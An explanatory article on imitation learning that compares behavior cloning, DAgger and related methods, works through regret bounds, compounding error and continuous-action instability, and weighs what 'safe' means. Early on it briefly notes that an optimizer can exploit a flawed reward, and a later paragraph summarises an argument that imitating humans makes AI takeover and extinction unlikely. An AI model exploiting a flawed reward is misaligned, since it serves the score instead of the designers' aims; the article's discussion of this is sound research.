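# Imitation Learning Without Expert Rewards or Expert Queries, and What It Means for Safety

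## What an imitation learner can take from the expert

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task by copying an expert that can already do it. It is also called learning from demonstration or apprenticeship learning. The expert, or demonstrator, may be a person, a hand-written program or another AI system. The system that copies it is the learner, or imitator. According to *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025), the learner generally aims only to reproduce the expert's behavior, not to outdo it.

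The main alternative to imitation learning is reinforcement learning, in which designers write a reward function that gives situations and actions a numerical score, and the learner finds out by trial and error how to score highly. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) warns that good rewards are hard to design, that an optimizer can exploit a flawed reward in undesirable ways, and that the trial and error may itself be costly or unsafe. Demonstrating a behavior is often easier than writing a reward for it. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives robotic grasping as a case where anyone can demonstrate the behavior but few could write a reward that produces it.

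Many imitation methods still rely on some kind of reward, or on an expert who stays available to answer questions. The most minimal methods have neither and learn only from recordings of the expert. How much this limits the learner, and whether the resulting copy is safe to run, depend on exactly what the learner lacks.

### A car that learns from recorded driving

A computer can record camera images and a driver's use of the wheel and pedals over weeks of driving. Most systems that go straight from sensors to motion learn from human driving logs like these, according to *DriveZero* (2026).

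Each stored moment pairs a situation, called a state, with an action. The sequence of pairs from a whole drive is a trajectory, and the number of steps in it is the horizon, written H. A car that picks a steering angle five times a second has a horizon of 3,000 on a ten-minute trip. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The driver has a policy, though she could not write it down, and the engineers want to fit one that behaves the same way.

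To say how well they have done, theorists assume that some reward function scores every step. Write J for the total reward a policy can expect over a trajectory. The imitator's regret is then

J(expert) − J(imitator).

The learner never sees this reward, which is used only to grade the result. This is why we can measure the regret of a method that learns without rewards. Foster and colleagues also stress that the expert can be any policy, including a suboptimal one. Zero regret means that the car scores as well as the person who taught it, who may not drive very well.

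### Four resources that are easy to confuse

**Recorded demonstrations** normally contain both situations and actions. People usually collect them for robots by teleoperation, steering the machine with a joystick or keyboard. Some recordings leave out the actions. Dashcam footage, for example, shows where a car went but not what the driver did with the wheel, so the learner has to infer the actions. Other recordings could contain more than the action chosen. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis give the example of a car at a crossroads, where a log of an expert's choice contains only "right", but a neural network acting as the expert could provide its full probabilities, say 80% right and 20% left. Estimating those probabilities from logged choices would take many visits to the same crossroads. They class learning from full probabilities as knowledge distillation rather than imitation proper.

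Logs of human driving also have gaps. *DriveZero* points out that they record only one future for each scene, even where several actions would have been fine, and that they contain few recovery maneuvers because competent drivers seldom need them.

**A reward function** may be given or inferred. Designers who supply one may get it wrong, and Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, warn that even a reward that rarely departs from the designers' true aims can lead to very bad outcomes. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward that would explain the demonstrations and then trains on it in the ordinary way, so a learner that was given no reward may still use one. The inference is badly underdetermined. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that infinitely many reward functions make the same expert optimal, including a reward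 of zero everywhere, so the method needs some further principle to choose among them.

**Expert queries** are requests, during learning or use, for the expert's help in a situation the learner has reached. The learner may ask which action the expert would take, or how likely she would be to take each action. It may also hand control to her. *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* (2019) describes a scheme in which the expert takes over for a single step and the learner observes only what happens next. According to the paper, even this assumes much stronger access to the expert than a set of recordings does.

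**Environment interaction** means the learner's own trial runs. On real machines, these use up time, equipment and energy, and often require a person to handle supervision and resets (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, *Physical AI*, 2026). A failed run may also break something. Trial runs are sometimes confused with queries because an expert is often present for both. The time a safety driver spends watching is part of what a trial run requires, but the software makes a query if it hands her the wheel.

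Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, sort imitation methods by whether they need the environment and whether they need an expert who answers queries. With columns for demonstrations and reward added, the main families look like this:

| Family | Recorded demonstrations | Reward function | Expert queries | Environment interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | Yes | None | No | No |
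| DAgger | Yes, to start | None | Yes | Yes |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Yes | Inferred | No | Usually |
| Adversarial imitation | Yes | Learned stand-in | No | Usually |
| Reinforcement learning | No | Given | No | Usually |

There are exceptions. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis list several recent inverse reinforcement learning methods, and one adversarial method, that run entirely on stored data. Offline reinforcement learning also works from logs, provided that they contain rewards. Adversarial imitation trains a second network to tell the learner's behavior from the expert's and rewards the learner when that network classifies its behavior as the expert's, so it uses a reward, but not one written by a person.

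### Behavior cloning

Behavior cloning is the only method in the table that needs nothing beyond the recordings. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes the short procedure in full.

The engineers cut all the trajectories into one pile of M situation–action pairs and forget which pair followed which. They choose a policy with adjustable parameters, typically a neural network, and a loss that measures how far its output lies from what the expert did. For a steering angle the loss can be the squared difference between the two angles. For a choice from a short list, such as left, right or straight on, the standard loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the policy gave to the expert's choice. If the policy gave it 90%, the loss is about 0.1; if it gave it 1%, about 4.6. Training looks for the parameters that make the average loss over the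 pile,

(1/M) × Σ loss(expert's action, policy's output),

as small as possible. The program shuffles the pile, takes a small batch, computes which change in the parameters would lower the loss on that batch, makes a small change in that direction, and moves on to the next batch, for as many passes as the engineers choose.

This is ordinary supervised learning, the same procedure that fits a program to labeled photographs. At no point in it does the car move.

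### Compounding error

Unlike a photograph classifier's mistakes, a cloned driving policy's mistakes affect its next input. If the policy steers slightly wide, the car drifts half a meter towards the curb. The driver almost never let that happen, so the recordings contain few examples of what to do there. The policy's next output is therefore likely to be worse, which takes the car further from anything in the recordings. Small mistakes grow in this way as they lead the learner into situations the demonstrations don't cover, which is known as compounding error. In the classical analysis, the number of mistakes can grow with the square of the horizon in the worst case.

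*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) gives two examples of imitation learners failing in situations the expert's recordings did not cover. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, the researchers cloned a human player's steering on a track that floats in space and counted how often the kart fell off per lap. More recorded laps did not help, because the laps were nearly all alike and none showed how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program, the clone often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped from well back, so no recording showed what to do when Mario was right up against an obstacle.

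### DAgger

The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. For the car it would run as follows.

1. The expert drives, and the engineers clone a first policy from the recordings.
2. The car drives under its current policy and stores every situation it gets into, including the bad ones.
3. The expert labels each of those situations with the action she would have taken.
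4. The engineers add the new pairs to all the earlier ones and train a new policy on the whole pile.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a set number of rounds, and the engineers keep the policy that does best in validation.

The expert now labels situations that the learner itself reached, so the data cover the places where this particular learner goes wrong. As a precaution, the algorithm can leave the expert partly in charge during step 2, using her action at each moment with a probability that shrinks from round to round. Ross and colleagues found that the simplest version, in which the expert is in control only for the first round, often worked best. After 15 rounds in the kart game, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off the track.

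### What a query costs

The same paper shows roughly how much labeling the method requires. On the kart track, each round was one lap, or about 1,000 labels, and there were 20 rounds, so the human player had to provide about 20,000 steering decisions. At the controller's rate of five a second, a lap takes a little over three minutes, which is tolerable for a game. The Mario experiment used 5,000 data points a round, about 100,000 in all, but no human had to label them because the expert was a program with full access to the game's internal state.

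When the expert is a person, answering queries takes her time and attention. The task is also odd, because she has to name a steering angle for a car that doesn't respond to her. On a real road, somebody also has to keep the partly trained car from hitting anything. Foster and colleagues describe live access to the expert as costly or infeasible in many applications, and they give this as one reason learning from fixed recordings still dominates in practice.

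A learner can query the expert less often by asking only when it is unsure. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023) tested this on Cartpole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. Its learner performed as well as learners that query at every step, with far fewer queries. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) simulated an expert travel agent who passes on clients' tastes in restaurants. Their imitator queried her on about 487 of 32,768 steps, or 1.5%. The expert must still remain available, because the queries become rarer but there is no fixed point after which they stop.

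When the expert is a model, each query takes computation. The model can answer at any time and can give a probability for every option instead of a single choice. On-policy distillation, in which a teacher model scores every token (a word or piece of a word) that a student model writes, would be infeasible with a human teacher. However, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis remark that algorithmic experts are often slow and use a lot of memory, which is one reason for cloning them.

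### Recoverability and realizability

How much the missing queries matter depends partly on how forgiving the task is. Recoverability puts a number on that. Let Q(s, a) be the reward still to come if the learner takes action a in situation s and the expert acts from then on. The recoverability constant μ is the largest value, over all situations, actions and time steps, of

Q(s, expert's action) − Q(s, a).

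μ is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A twitch of the steering wheel loses almost nothing on a wide, empty road, but beside a ravine it may lose all the remaining reward. Because μ is a maximum, one such bend is enough to make it large. Swamy and colleagues illustrate the problem with two toy environments. In LOOP, the learner can enter a state that no demonstration covers and keep making errors until time runs out. In CLIFF, a single mistake drops the learner into a state that not even the expert can leave, so μ is about as large as it can be.

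A small μ means only that recovery from a mistake is possible. The definition assumes that the expert takes over after the mistake, but a cloned car has no expert on board, so it can recover only if it has learned how.

Realizability is the assumption that the expert's true policy is among those the learner considers. Foster and colleagues state it as a standard condition and mostly assume it. If it fails, no amount of data will produce an exact copy. The kart controller computed its steering as a weighted sum of the color values in an image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels, and it is hard to believe that the human player steered that way. DAgger still did well there, so a learner can succeed in practice without realizability, but any guarantee that relies on the assumption is undermined. Cohen and colleagues, whose own theorems need realizability, concede that a computational model of a demonstrator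 will always differ somewhat from the demonstrator.

### Three things people mean by "safe"

Much of the theory offers **low average regret**, meaning that the imitator scores nearly as well as the expert on average over many trips. Engineers and regulators more often want a **low probability of a rare disaster**. In the debate about advanced AI, "safe" can mean **no risk of human extinction**.

Low average regret does not imply a low probability of disaster. Suppose each trip gets a score between 0 and 1, and any trip that ends in a crash gets 0. The human driver has a fatal crash once in a million trips. Clone A drives exactly as she does, except that it has a fatal crash once in a thousand trips. Clone B crashes no more often than she does, but it brakes too early and arrives late, which lowers its score by 0.01 on every trip. Clone A's average regret is at most 0.001 and clone B's is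 0.01, so A is at least ten times better by this measure, even though it has about a thousand fatal crashes in a million trips and B has about one.

Because the score is bounded, a death counts for no more than a hundred late arrivals. Scoring a crash at minus a million instead would make the standard regret guarantees very weak, since they loosen in proportion to the range of possible scores. Cohen and colleagues object to bounded losses because they give catastrophes too little weight. They argue that a rise in an event's probability from 1% to 2% should worry us far less than a rise from one in a billion to 1%, although the increases are about the same size. People keep truly devastating events very rare, and a demonstrator who never allows an event may have an arbitrarily good reason for preventing it. They add that averaging over trips assumes a fresh start after each one, which suits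 a driving agent that gets a new car after every crash but not one with "only one car to burn".

Instead of low regret, they offer a relative standard, under which an event that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout stays unlikely with the imitator. A faithful copy of a drunk driver meets this standard even though it drives dangerously. Gao and colleagues define safety as keeping risks within stated limits during learning as well as operation, so someone has to set those limits. Because the definition covers learning, it also counts the risk of trial runs in which DAgger and most adversarial methods, unlike behavior cloning, put a partly trained policy on the road.

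Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced system trained to imitate people would very likely not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that gained such control and then let everyone die would be an extremely poor imitation of a human. Their claim covers only extinction, so Clone A's thousand fatal crashes don't contradict it.

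## Proofs on discrete actions and the value of asking the expert

Most theory of imitation learning concerns tasks in which the learner picks each action from a finite list, such as left, right or straight on. Each action either matches the expert's or doesn't, so theorists can count the mistakes and work out how much each one reduces performance. Early proofs gave better guarantees for learners that can query the expert. Later work showed that plain cloning often has an equally good guarantee, and the newest results identify conditions under which queries still help.

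### The classical bound

Suppose the expert always takes the same action in the same situation and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, so a trajectory of H steps earns at most H. Let ε be the probability that the clone's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the situations the expert encounters. Engineers can estimate ε by testing the clone on recordings held back from training.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a regret bound that grows as H²ε. A short version of the argument appears in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020). Until its first mistake, the clone has done exactly what the expert would have done. It is therefore still in the kind of situation that the recordings cover, and its chance of a mistake at the next step is about ε. The chance that the first mistake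 comes at step t is then ε(1−ε)^(t−1). Now assume the worst, which is that after one mistake the clone is lost and earns nothing more. A first mistake at step t costs up to H−t+1, and the expected loss is

Hε + (H−1)ε(1−ε) + … + ε(1−ε)^(H−1).

This sum is at most about H²ε/2 and never exceeds H. One factor of H comes from the number of steps at which the clone can make a mistake, and the other from the reward that a single mistake can lose.

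A clone that errs once in 10,000 decisions makes a mistake on about 9.5% of 1,000-step laps, on average about halfway through. Under the worst-case assumption, it loses an average of about 48 points out of 1,000 per lap. If each mistake lost only the point for its own step, the average loss would be 0.1 points.

Ross and Bagnell constructed an environment in which some policies with error rate ε do lose this much. However, Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behavior cloning has no regret in that environment after seeing a single expert trajectory. The example therefore proves that a policy with a given error rate can do badly, but not that cloning would ever produce such a policy.

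### How DAgger removes a factor of H

DAgger has a bound of order μHε, where the recoverability constant μ is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

The proof by Ross and colleagues compares a chain of imaginary drivers. Driver t lets the learner act for the first t steps and the expert for the rest, so driver 0 is the expert and driver H is the learner. Drivers t−1 and t differ only in who acts at step t, since the expert acts after that step in both cases. The switch loses nothing if the learner and the expert would choose the same action at step t, and at most μ if they disagree. Adding up the H differences gives a regret of at most μHε.

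In this bound, ε is the learner's error rate in situations that the learner reaches, whereas the classical bound uses its error rate in situations that the expert reaches. Recordings of the expert aren't enough to measure the learner's error rate in the situations it reaches, so DAgger asks the expert to label those situations. Each new policy is the best fit to all the labels so far. For suitable loss functions, a standard result on online learning guarantees that the average error over the rounds approaches the error of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. At least one policy in the sequence must do as well as the average, and that policy has a low error rate in the situations it reaches.

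The guarantee is no better than the classical bound if one mistake can ruin nearly the whole run, because μ is then close to H. The proof also needs a very large number of rounds. With a fixed number of trial runs per round, that number grows as μ²H², which is about a million rounds for a 1,000-step lap with μ = 1, whereas DAgger needed only 15 in the kart game.

### Limits that apply to every method

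These results left open whether cloning is actually worse or only has a weaker proven guarantee. To find out, Rajaraman and colleagues asked how well any method could do with N expert trajectories. They studied the tabular case, in which there are S possible situations and the learner can't use what it sees in one to infer anything about the others. The policy is a separate lookup table for each time step.

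In this case the clone can go wrong only in situations missing from the recordings. A situation that occurs with probability p at a given step is missing from all N recorded trajectories with probability (1−p)^N. It therefore adds p(1−p)^N to the error rate, which is less than 0.37/N for any p. With S situations the error rate is at most of order S/N, and the classical bound then gives a regret of at most order SH²/N.

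They then proved that in the worst case no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor, even if it can query the expert at every step. In the environment they built for the proof, any action other than the expert's leads to a dead end with no reward for the rest of the episode. The expert's action leads to a new situation drawn at random, and nearly all the situations are rare, with a probability of about 1/N each. After N episodes, about 37% of the rare situations have never come up at a given step, and the learner can only guess if it meets one of them there later.

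Querying the expert doesn't help in this environment. A learner that follows the expert's answers produces the same data as a recording of the expert. If it takes any other action, it enters the dead end and learns nothing more about the expert until the next episode.

An exact model of how the environment responds to actions does help. The researchers' algorithm MIMIC-MD uses such a model and splits the recordings into two halves. It copies the expert in situations that appear in the first half, and elsewhere picks actions that would make its visits resemble those in the second half. Its regret is at most of order SH^1.5/N, which is about 32 times better than cloning for H = 1,000. No method with such a model can guarantee regret below order SH/N.

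The tabular bound for cloning also holds, up to a logarithmic factor, when the expert acts partly at random. This is surprising because it takes many visits to a crossroads to learn that a driver turns right there 80% of the time. But a clone can match her score on average without learning that probability. Suppose the engineers record one visit, and their clone always repeats the turn she made. Of all the data sets they might have collected, 80% would give a clone that always turns right and 20% a clone that always turns left, so the average score over data sets equals hers. The engineers have only one data set, though, and their clone may be one that always turns left.

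### Treating each trajectory as one sample

Foster, Block and Misra found a better guarantee for cloning by analyzing whole trajectories instead of individual steps. Their learner is ordinary behavior cloning with log loss, −ln p. It picks the policy with the smallest total loss from a finite set of candidates. Because adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, the loss summed over one trajectory is −ln of the probability of all the choices in it. The learner therefore picks the policy under which the recorded trajectories were most likely. This is maximum likelihood estimation with N independent samples, each a whole trajectory.

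The argument takes only a few lines when the expert and all the candidates are deterministic. L denotes the natural logarithm of the number of candidates.

1. Call a candidate bad if it would depart from the expert somewhere along more than a fraction p of trajectories.
2. A particular bad candidate agrees with all N recordings with probability at most (1−p)^N, which is less than e^(−pN).
3. There are at most e^L bad candidates, so the chance that even one of them fits all the recordings is below e^(L−pN). This becomes small once p is somewhat larger than L/N.
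4. By realizability, the expert's own policy is among the candidates, so at least one candidate fits perfectly. The learner picks a perfect fit, which is very unlikely to be bad.

The clone thus departs from the expert on at most about a fraction L/N of trajectories. Each of those trajectories loses at most R, the largest total reward available, so the regret is at most about RL/N.

The horizon H doesn't appear in L/N. The older analysis used L/N as the error rate for a single step and then multiplied it by H to allow for mistakes at every step. But the multiplication doesn't account for the fact that a candidate that errs at many different steps is easier to rule out from the recordings. If R doesn't grow with the horizon, for example because the only reward is one mark for a correct final answer, the bound doesn't depend on the horizon.

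For experts who act partly at random, the same authors compare the two distributions over trajectories by their squared Hellinger distance,

½ × Σ (√P(trajectory) − √Q(trajectory))²,

which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Maximum likelihood brings this distance down to about L/N, and the regret is then at most of order R√(L/N). The square root makes this much weaker than the bound for deterministic experts, but it holds with high probability for the particular clone that the engineers end up with.

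The improvement depends on shared parameters. A neural network that uses the same weights at every step is one policy, so it is counted once in L. If each step has its own policy, the number of combinations multiplies, L becomes H times as large, and the missing factor of H returns. The tabular case uses a separate lookup table for each step, which is why its H² is consistent with the newer result.

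Foster and colleagues also proved a lower bound. Without further assumptions, and when data is counted in trajectories, no method can improve on log-loss cloning by more than a constant factor, even if it queries the expert throughout its trial runs. Rare situations illustrate why. Suppose that on one trip in 10,000 a warning light comes on at the start and stays on, and that every wrong response to it loses one point. There is a 37% chance that the light never comes on in 10,000 trips, whether those are recordings of the expert or trial runs with her in the passenger seat. If it never comes on, the learner has no chance to ask her how to respond to it.

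### A worked example

If H = 1,000, the total reward is at most 1,000, L = 20 and N = 10,000 trajectories, then L/N = 0.002. Ignoring constants, the classical bound for cloning is H² × 0.002 = 2,000, which is vacuous because a policy can lose at most 1,000. The log-loss bound for cloning is 1,000 × 0.002 = 2. With μ = 1, DAgger's bound is also 1 × 1,000 × 0.002 = 2. So DAgger's apparent advantage over cloning came from a loose analysis of cloning.

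The comparison changes if mistakes are unrecoverable or if each step has its own policy.

| Case | Cloning, classical bound | Cloning, log-loss bound | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy for all steps, μ = 1 | 2,000 | 2 | 2 |
| One policy for all steps, μ = 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 2,000 |
| Separate policy for each step (L = 20 for each), μ = 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2 |

Queries do help in the last row, because an expert who can easily undo any mistake makes up for the lack of shared parameters. For the expert who acts partly at random, the log-loss bound in the first row would be about 45 instead of 2.

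These figures are useful for comparing methods, but not for certifying a real system. L = 20 corresponds to about 485 million candidate policies, fewer than the values a single 32-bit parameter can take. If we count every setting of the kart controller's 1,425 weights as a candidate, L is about 31,600 and the log-loss bound rises to about 3,200, which is vacuous again. More refined ways of measuring the candidate set can lower the bound, but the gap between provable and observed performance remains wide.

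### Paying by the label

Counting cost in trajectories means that a query-based learner pays for a label at every step of a trial run, whether or not it needs them all. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count labeled situations instead. Their method, STAGGER, is a version of DAgger that asks one question per trial run:

1. The learner runs its current policy.
2. It picks one moment of the run at random and asks what the expert would have done there.
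3. It multiplies the weight of each candidate policy by the probability that the candidate gave to the expert's answer.
4. It starts the next run with the new weights.

For a deterministic expert whose policy is among the candidates, STAGGER's regret after n labels is at most about μHL/n. In the worked example, STAGGER reaches a regret of 2 with 10,000 labels, while cloning needs 10,000 whole trajectories, or 10 million labeled steps, to reach the same regret.

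A query usually costs more than one step of a recording. Li and Zhang show that if it costs C times as much, STAGGER has the better guarantee when C is well below R/μ, which is 1,000 in the example. R/μ falls to 1 when a single mistake can lose all the reward, and queries then have no advantage even if each one costs the same as a recorded step.

The measured savings in labels were far smaller than a thousandfold. STAGGER was tested on four simulated walking and running tasks with 1,000 steps each. It matched or beat cloning on several of them with half as many labels, and the gains were smaller on the easier tasks. The expert was a neural network, so the labels took almost no effort to produce.

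They also tried starting from recordings and then asking questions. In their example, an agent drives along the edge of a cliff, where any wrong action is fatal. Occasionally the road leads onto a safe slope, where a wrong action takes the agent to a rest area that it can leave only if it knows how. The expert never visits the rest area, so no recording shows the way out. A clone will eventually get stuck in the rest area unless it has seen nearly all of the slope. A learner that relies on queries alone keeps falling off the cliff before it can ask about much else. The hybrid learner learns to drive along the cliff from recordings and needs only a few queries about the rest area. The researchers proved that it can match the expert exactly in this environment with far less data than either method needs alone.

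The environment is artificial, but it suggests a sensible way to combine recordings with queries. The learner can learn from recordings to avoid irreversible mistakes, so that it is still able to ask the expert about the others.

### Experts who slip

All of the guarantees so far compare the learner with the expert as she actually behaves, careless mistakes included. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, ask instead what it takes to match the expert as she would be without the slips. In their model, the learner observes a noisy policy:

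noisy policy = (1 − η) × clean policy + η × noise.

At every step, with probability η, the action comes from the noise distribution instead of the clean expert. The noise could be a driver's twitch, a typo, or a poor word choice by a teacher model, which usually picks its words partly at random.

In this model, learning from recordings can require an extremely large number of them, because a slip also affects everything that follows it. In a 1,000-step calculation, for example, one wrong digit spoils the rest, so a recording shows how to do the last step properly only if all the earlier steps were right. With a slip rate of 1%, about one recording in 23,000 is free of slips, and with 2%, about one in 590 million. The researchers prove that, in the worst case, the number of recordings any offline method needs grows exponentially with the horizon, even if the clean expert is deterministic and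 the learner knows exactly how the noise works. The problem starts when η is well above 1/H, which means a typical recording contains more than one slip.

Queries avoid this because the learner's own action decides what happens next. A wrong answer from the expert spoils one label but not the rest of the run, and the errors average out over many answers. For a deterministic clean expert, with L = 20, H = 1,000, a target regret of a tenth of the total reward and a 1% slip rate, the bounds (ignoring constants) give about 4.8 million recordings, or roughly 200 trial runs in which the expert labels every step. At a 2% slip rate, the number of recordings rises to more than 100 billion, while the number of trial runs hardly changes.

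When the clean expert acts partly at random, the guarantee for queries is much weaker. The number of trial runs needed by NAIL, the researchers' main algorithm, grows with the square of the horizon H. This growth is polynomial, but NAIL can still need billions of runs at H = 1,000.

Sriraman and colleagues tested the idea on a small language model that had to add 31 numbers, keep only the remainder after division by 7, and write out its working. The teacher had a 20% chance of making an error at each token, and everything it wrote after the first error was corrupted. Cloning learned nothing from this teacher. The standard forms of on-policy distillation, which query the teacher on the student's own output, also learned nothing, even after more than a million interactions. Two variants based on the new theory reached perfect accuracy. The main difference was that their student always wrote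 its most probable token, whereas the student in the standard forms picked tokens at random and so added its own errors. With a clean teacher, most of the methods worked and cloning learned fastest, as the earlier theory would predict.

The noise model may help explain why distillation with queries often beats cloning in practice. Another explanation is that realizability fails, for example because a small student can't represent everything a large teacher does.

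Whether the proof applies to human demonstrators depends largely on whether their faults look like noise. When the learner doesn't know the noise in advance, the proof requires the clean action to be clearly the most common answer. Slips can be frequent if they are spread over many different actions, but they must make up less than half of the answers if they always go the same way. A driver who takes the wrong lane by mistake on 60% of her visits to a junction looks exactly like a driver who prefers that lane. If she speeds on every trip, speeding is part of her policy, and asking her more questions will only confirm it. In the model, a slip is also equally likely at every step, which poorly describes someone who is getting tired.

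### What average regret leaves out

In the trajectory proof, the clone can depart from the expert on 0.2% of trips, and each departure is counted as a loss of the full 1,000 points. A regret of 2 could therefore mean that the clone loses everything on one trip in 500. The proof also shows that no event can be more than 0.2 percentage points more likely with the clone than with the expert, because the two behave identically on the other 99.8% of trips. This step is more useful for safety than the final result. But if the expert has one fatal crash in a million trips, the bound still permits the clone about 2,000. Guaranteeing at most one extra crash in a million trips would take 20 million recorded trips, even with the tiny candidate set of the worked example.

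The bounds also hold only if the clone drives in the same conditions as the expert did. If all the recordings come from summer, the bounds don't apply to driving in snow.

Regret bounds measure only the finished policy's performance, so they leave out the risk of the trial runs that query-based methods need. Li and Zhang state that they do not count interaction with the environment against an algorithm. STAGGER's 10,000 labels require 10,000 runs under a partly trained policy, and a crash in any of them would not affect the regret bound. Even the finished policy can include early versions of the learner. STAGGER's guarantee applies to a mixture that picks one of its 10,000 successive policies at random for each trip, so about one trip in 10,000 uses the policy from before the expert had answered any questions. That hardly affects average performance, but it would be reckless to put such a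 mixture on the road.

The counting arguments apply only when a clone can match the expert's actions exactly. A steering angle can take any value in a range, so a clone will almost never choose exactly the expert's angle. In some systems, even tiny differences grow exponentially with the horizon.

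## Proofs on continuous actions, where small errors can grow exponentially

Under the guarantee for log-loss behavior cloning, a steering angle is a mistake unless it matches the expert's exactly. If the driver turns the wheel 3.2 degrees and the clone turns it 3.2001, the error counts as much as a swerve into oncoming traffic, even though the clone has copied the driver almost perfectly.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) considers a task in which one number between 0 and 1 describes the situation and the expert's action never changes faster than that number. From n error-free examples, a learner can get within about 1/n of the expert's action, but its chance of matching that action exactly is zero, however large n is. Its mistake rate is therefore 100%, and multiplying that rate by the total reward gives a bound that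 allows the learner to lose all the reward.

Theorists therefore measure both the size of an error and how it grows or shrinks over later steps. An error of one millionth that grows by 10% a step exceeds 1 after about 145 steps, or 29 seconds for a car that updates its steering angle five times a second. A clone with an initial error a thousand times smaller reaches the same point only 72 steps later.

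Engineers can make a continuous action, such as a steering angle, discrete by rounding it, say to the nearest tenth of a degree. The clone can then match the expert's rounded angle exactly. But the car executes the rounded angle instead of the one the driver chose, and more data doesn't remove that difference. Cao and Xie (2026) prove in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* that the harm from rounding grows only polynomially with the horizon if the system is stable and the policy gives nearly the same action probabilities in nearly the same situations. Limiting only how fast the action can change still allows errors to grow exponentially.

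### Stability with and without the expert

A system is stable if the effects of a disturbance die out. Simchowitz and colleagues use a strong version of this idea. Take two runs of the same system, with states x and x′ and actions u and u′. The system is exponentially stable if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1 such that every pair of runs satisfies

distance between x and x′ after t steps ≤ Cρ^t × (initial distance) + Σ Cρ^(t−k) × (distance between the actions at step k),

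where the sum runs over the steps k from 1 to t. With C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, a single disturbance loses about 65% of its effect in ten steps. An error of size e at every step never pushes the run more than 10e off course.

A system is stable in open loop if this holds for actions fixed in advance. For example, a hanging pendulum with some friction comes to rest without any correction. A system is stable in closed loop if this holds while the expert acts and u stands for disturbances added to her actions. A broomstick balanced on a palm is stable only in closed loop, and only if the person balancing it is skilled.

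The clone's error depends on whether the system is stable while the clone is in control. If it is, Simchowitz and colleagues show that the error in operation is at most (2 + L) × C/(1−ρ) times the error on the expert's own trajectories, where L limits how fast the clone's action can change with the situation. With L = 1 and the constants above, that is a factor of 30, whatever the horizon. But a system that is stable by itself and with the expert can still be unstable with a close copy of the expert.

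### Two systems with identical recordings

The proof uses a pair of small systems. The state has two parts, x and y, and so does the action, u and v. Simchowitz and colleagues define the pair for a range of parameter values, one of which gives these numbers:

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next x | 1.4x + 0.6y + u | −0.9x + 0.6y + u |
| Next y | −0.6x + 0.2y + v | 0.2y + v |
| Expert's u | −1.4x − 0.6y | 0.9x − 0.6y |
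| Expert's v | 0.6x | 0 |

Both systems settle without any control input, and in both the expert brings x to 0 in one step. If every recording starts with x = 0, then x stays at 0, both experts choose u = −0.6y and v = 0, and y shrinks by 80% a step. The recordings from the two systems are identical, so the learner cannot tell which system it is in. It also has no example of what to do when x is not 0.

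Close to 0, any smooth policy is roughly linear, so a learner that has copied the expert's response to y chooses u = ax − 0.6y for some number a. In System 1, each step multiplies x by 1.4 + a, so x shrinks only if a is below −0.4. In System 2, each step multiplies x by a − 0.9, so x shrinks only if a is above −0.1. No value of a works in both. The best compromise, a = −0.25, makes x grow by 15% a step in either system, so an error of one millionth exceeds 1 after 99 steps.

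Doing nothing would have been safe in System 1, because a positive x pushes y down and a negative y pulls x back. When the learner copies the expert's −0.6y term, it cancels this pull without knowing what the expert does to replace it. The learner could keep the pull by ignoring y, but then it would no longer be imitating the expert.

The growth has to start from a small error. In the full construction, half of the runs begin in a separate region where the expert follows a curved function that the learner can only estimate. The estimate is slightly off, so the learner leaves that region with x slightly different from 0.

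Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a system of this kind. Random actions kept it closer to the expert's path over time than any of the learned policies did. As the ordinary clone trained, its error on held-back recordings fell while its error in operation rose, so engineers who checked only the held-back recordings, as is usual, would have missed the problem.

### What the lower bounds cover

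The general theorem concerns a whole family of such systems. With n recorded trajectories, a learner can bring its error on the expert's own trajectories down to about ε = n^(−s/k), where k is the number of variables in the curved function and s measures how smooth it is. But for any method that produces a "simple" policy, there is at least one system in the family where the error in operation is at least of order

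min(1.05^H × ε, 1/(ML²)),

where L and M limit how fast the policy and its slope can change. A simple policy is smooth, responds only to the current state, and adds the same kind of randomness everywhere, if it adds any. If s = 2 and k = 4, ε is 1/√n. Keeping the first term constant over 100 more steps would then take about 17,000 times as many recordings.

The bound holds however the method uses the recordings, so it covers behavior cloning, inverse reinforcement learning without further practice, and offline reinforcement learning. It holds even if the designers give the learner the exact costs it will face. The missing information is how the system responds to the learner's actions, so a reward function does not solve the problem. The failures are also not confined to rare runs, since large errors provably occur with a probability that does not shrink as the data grow.

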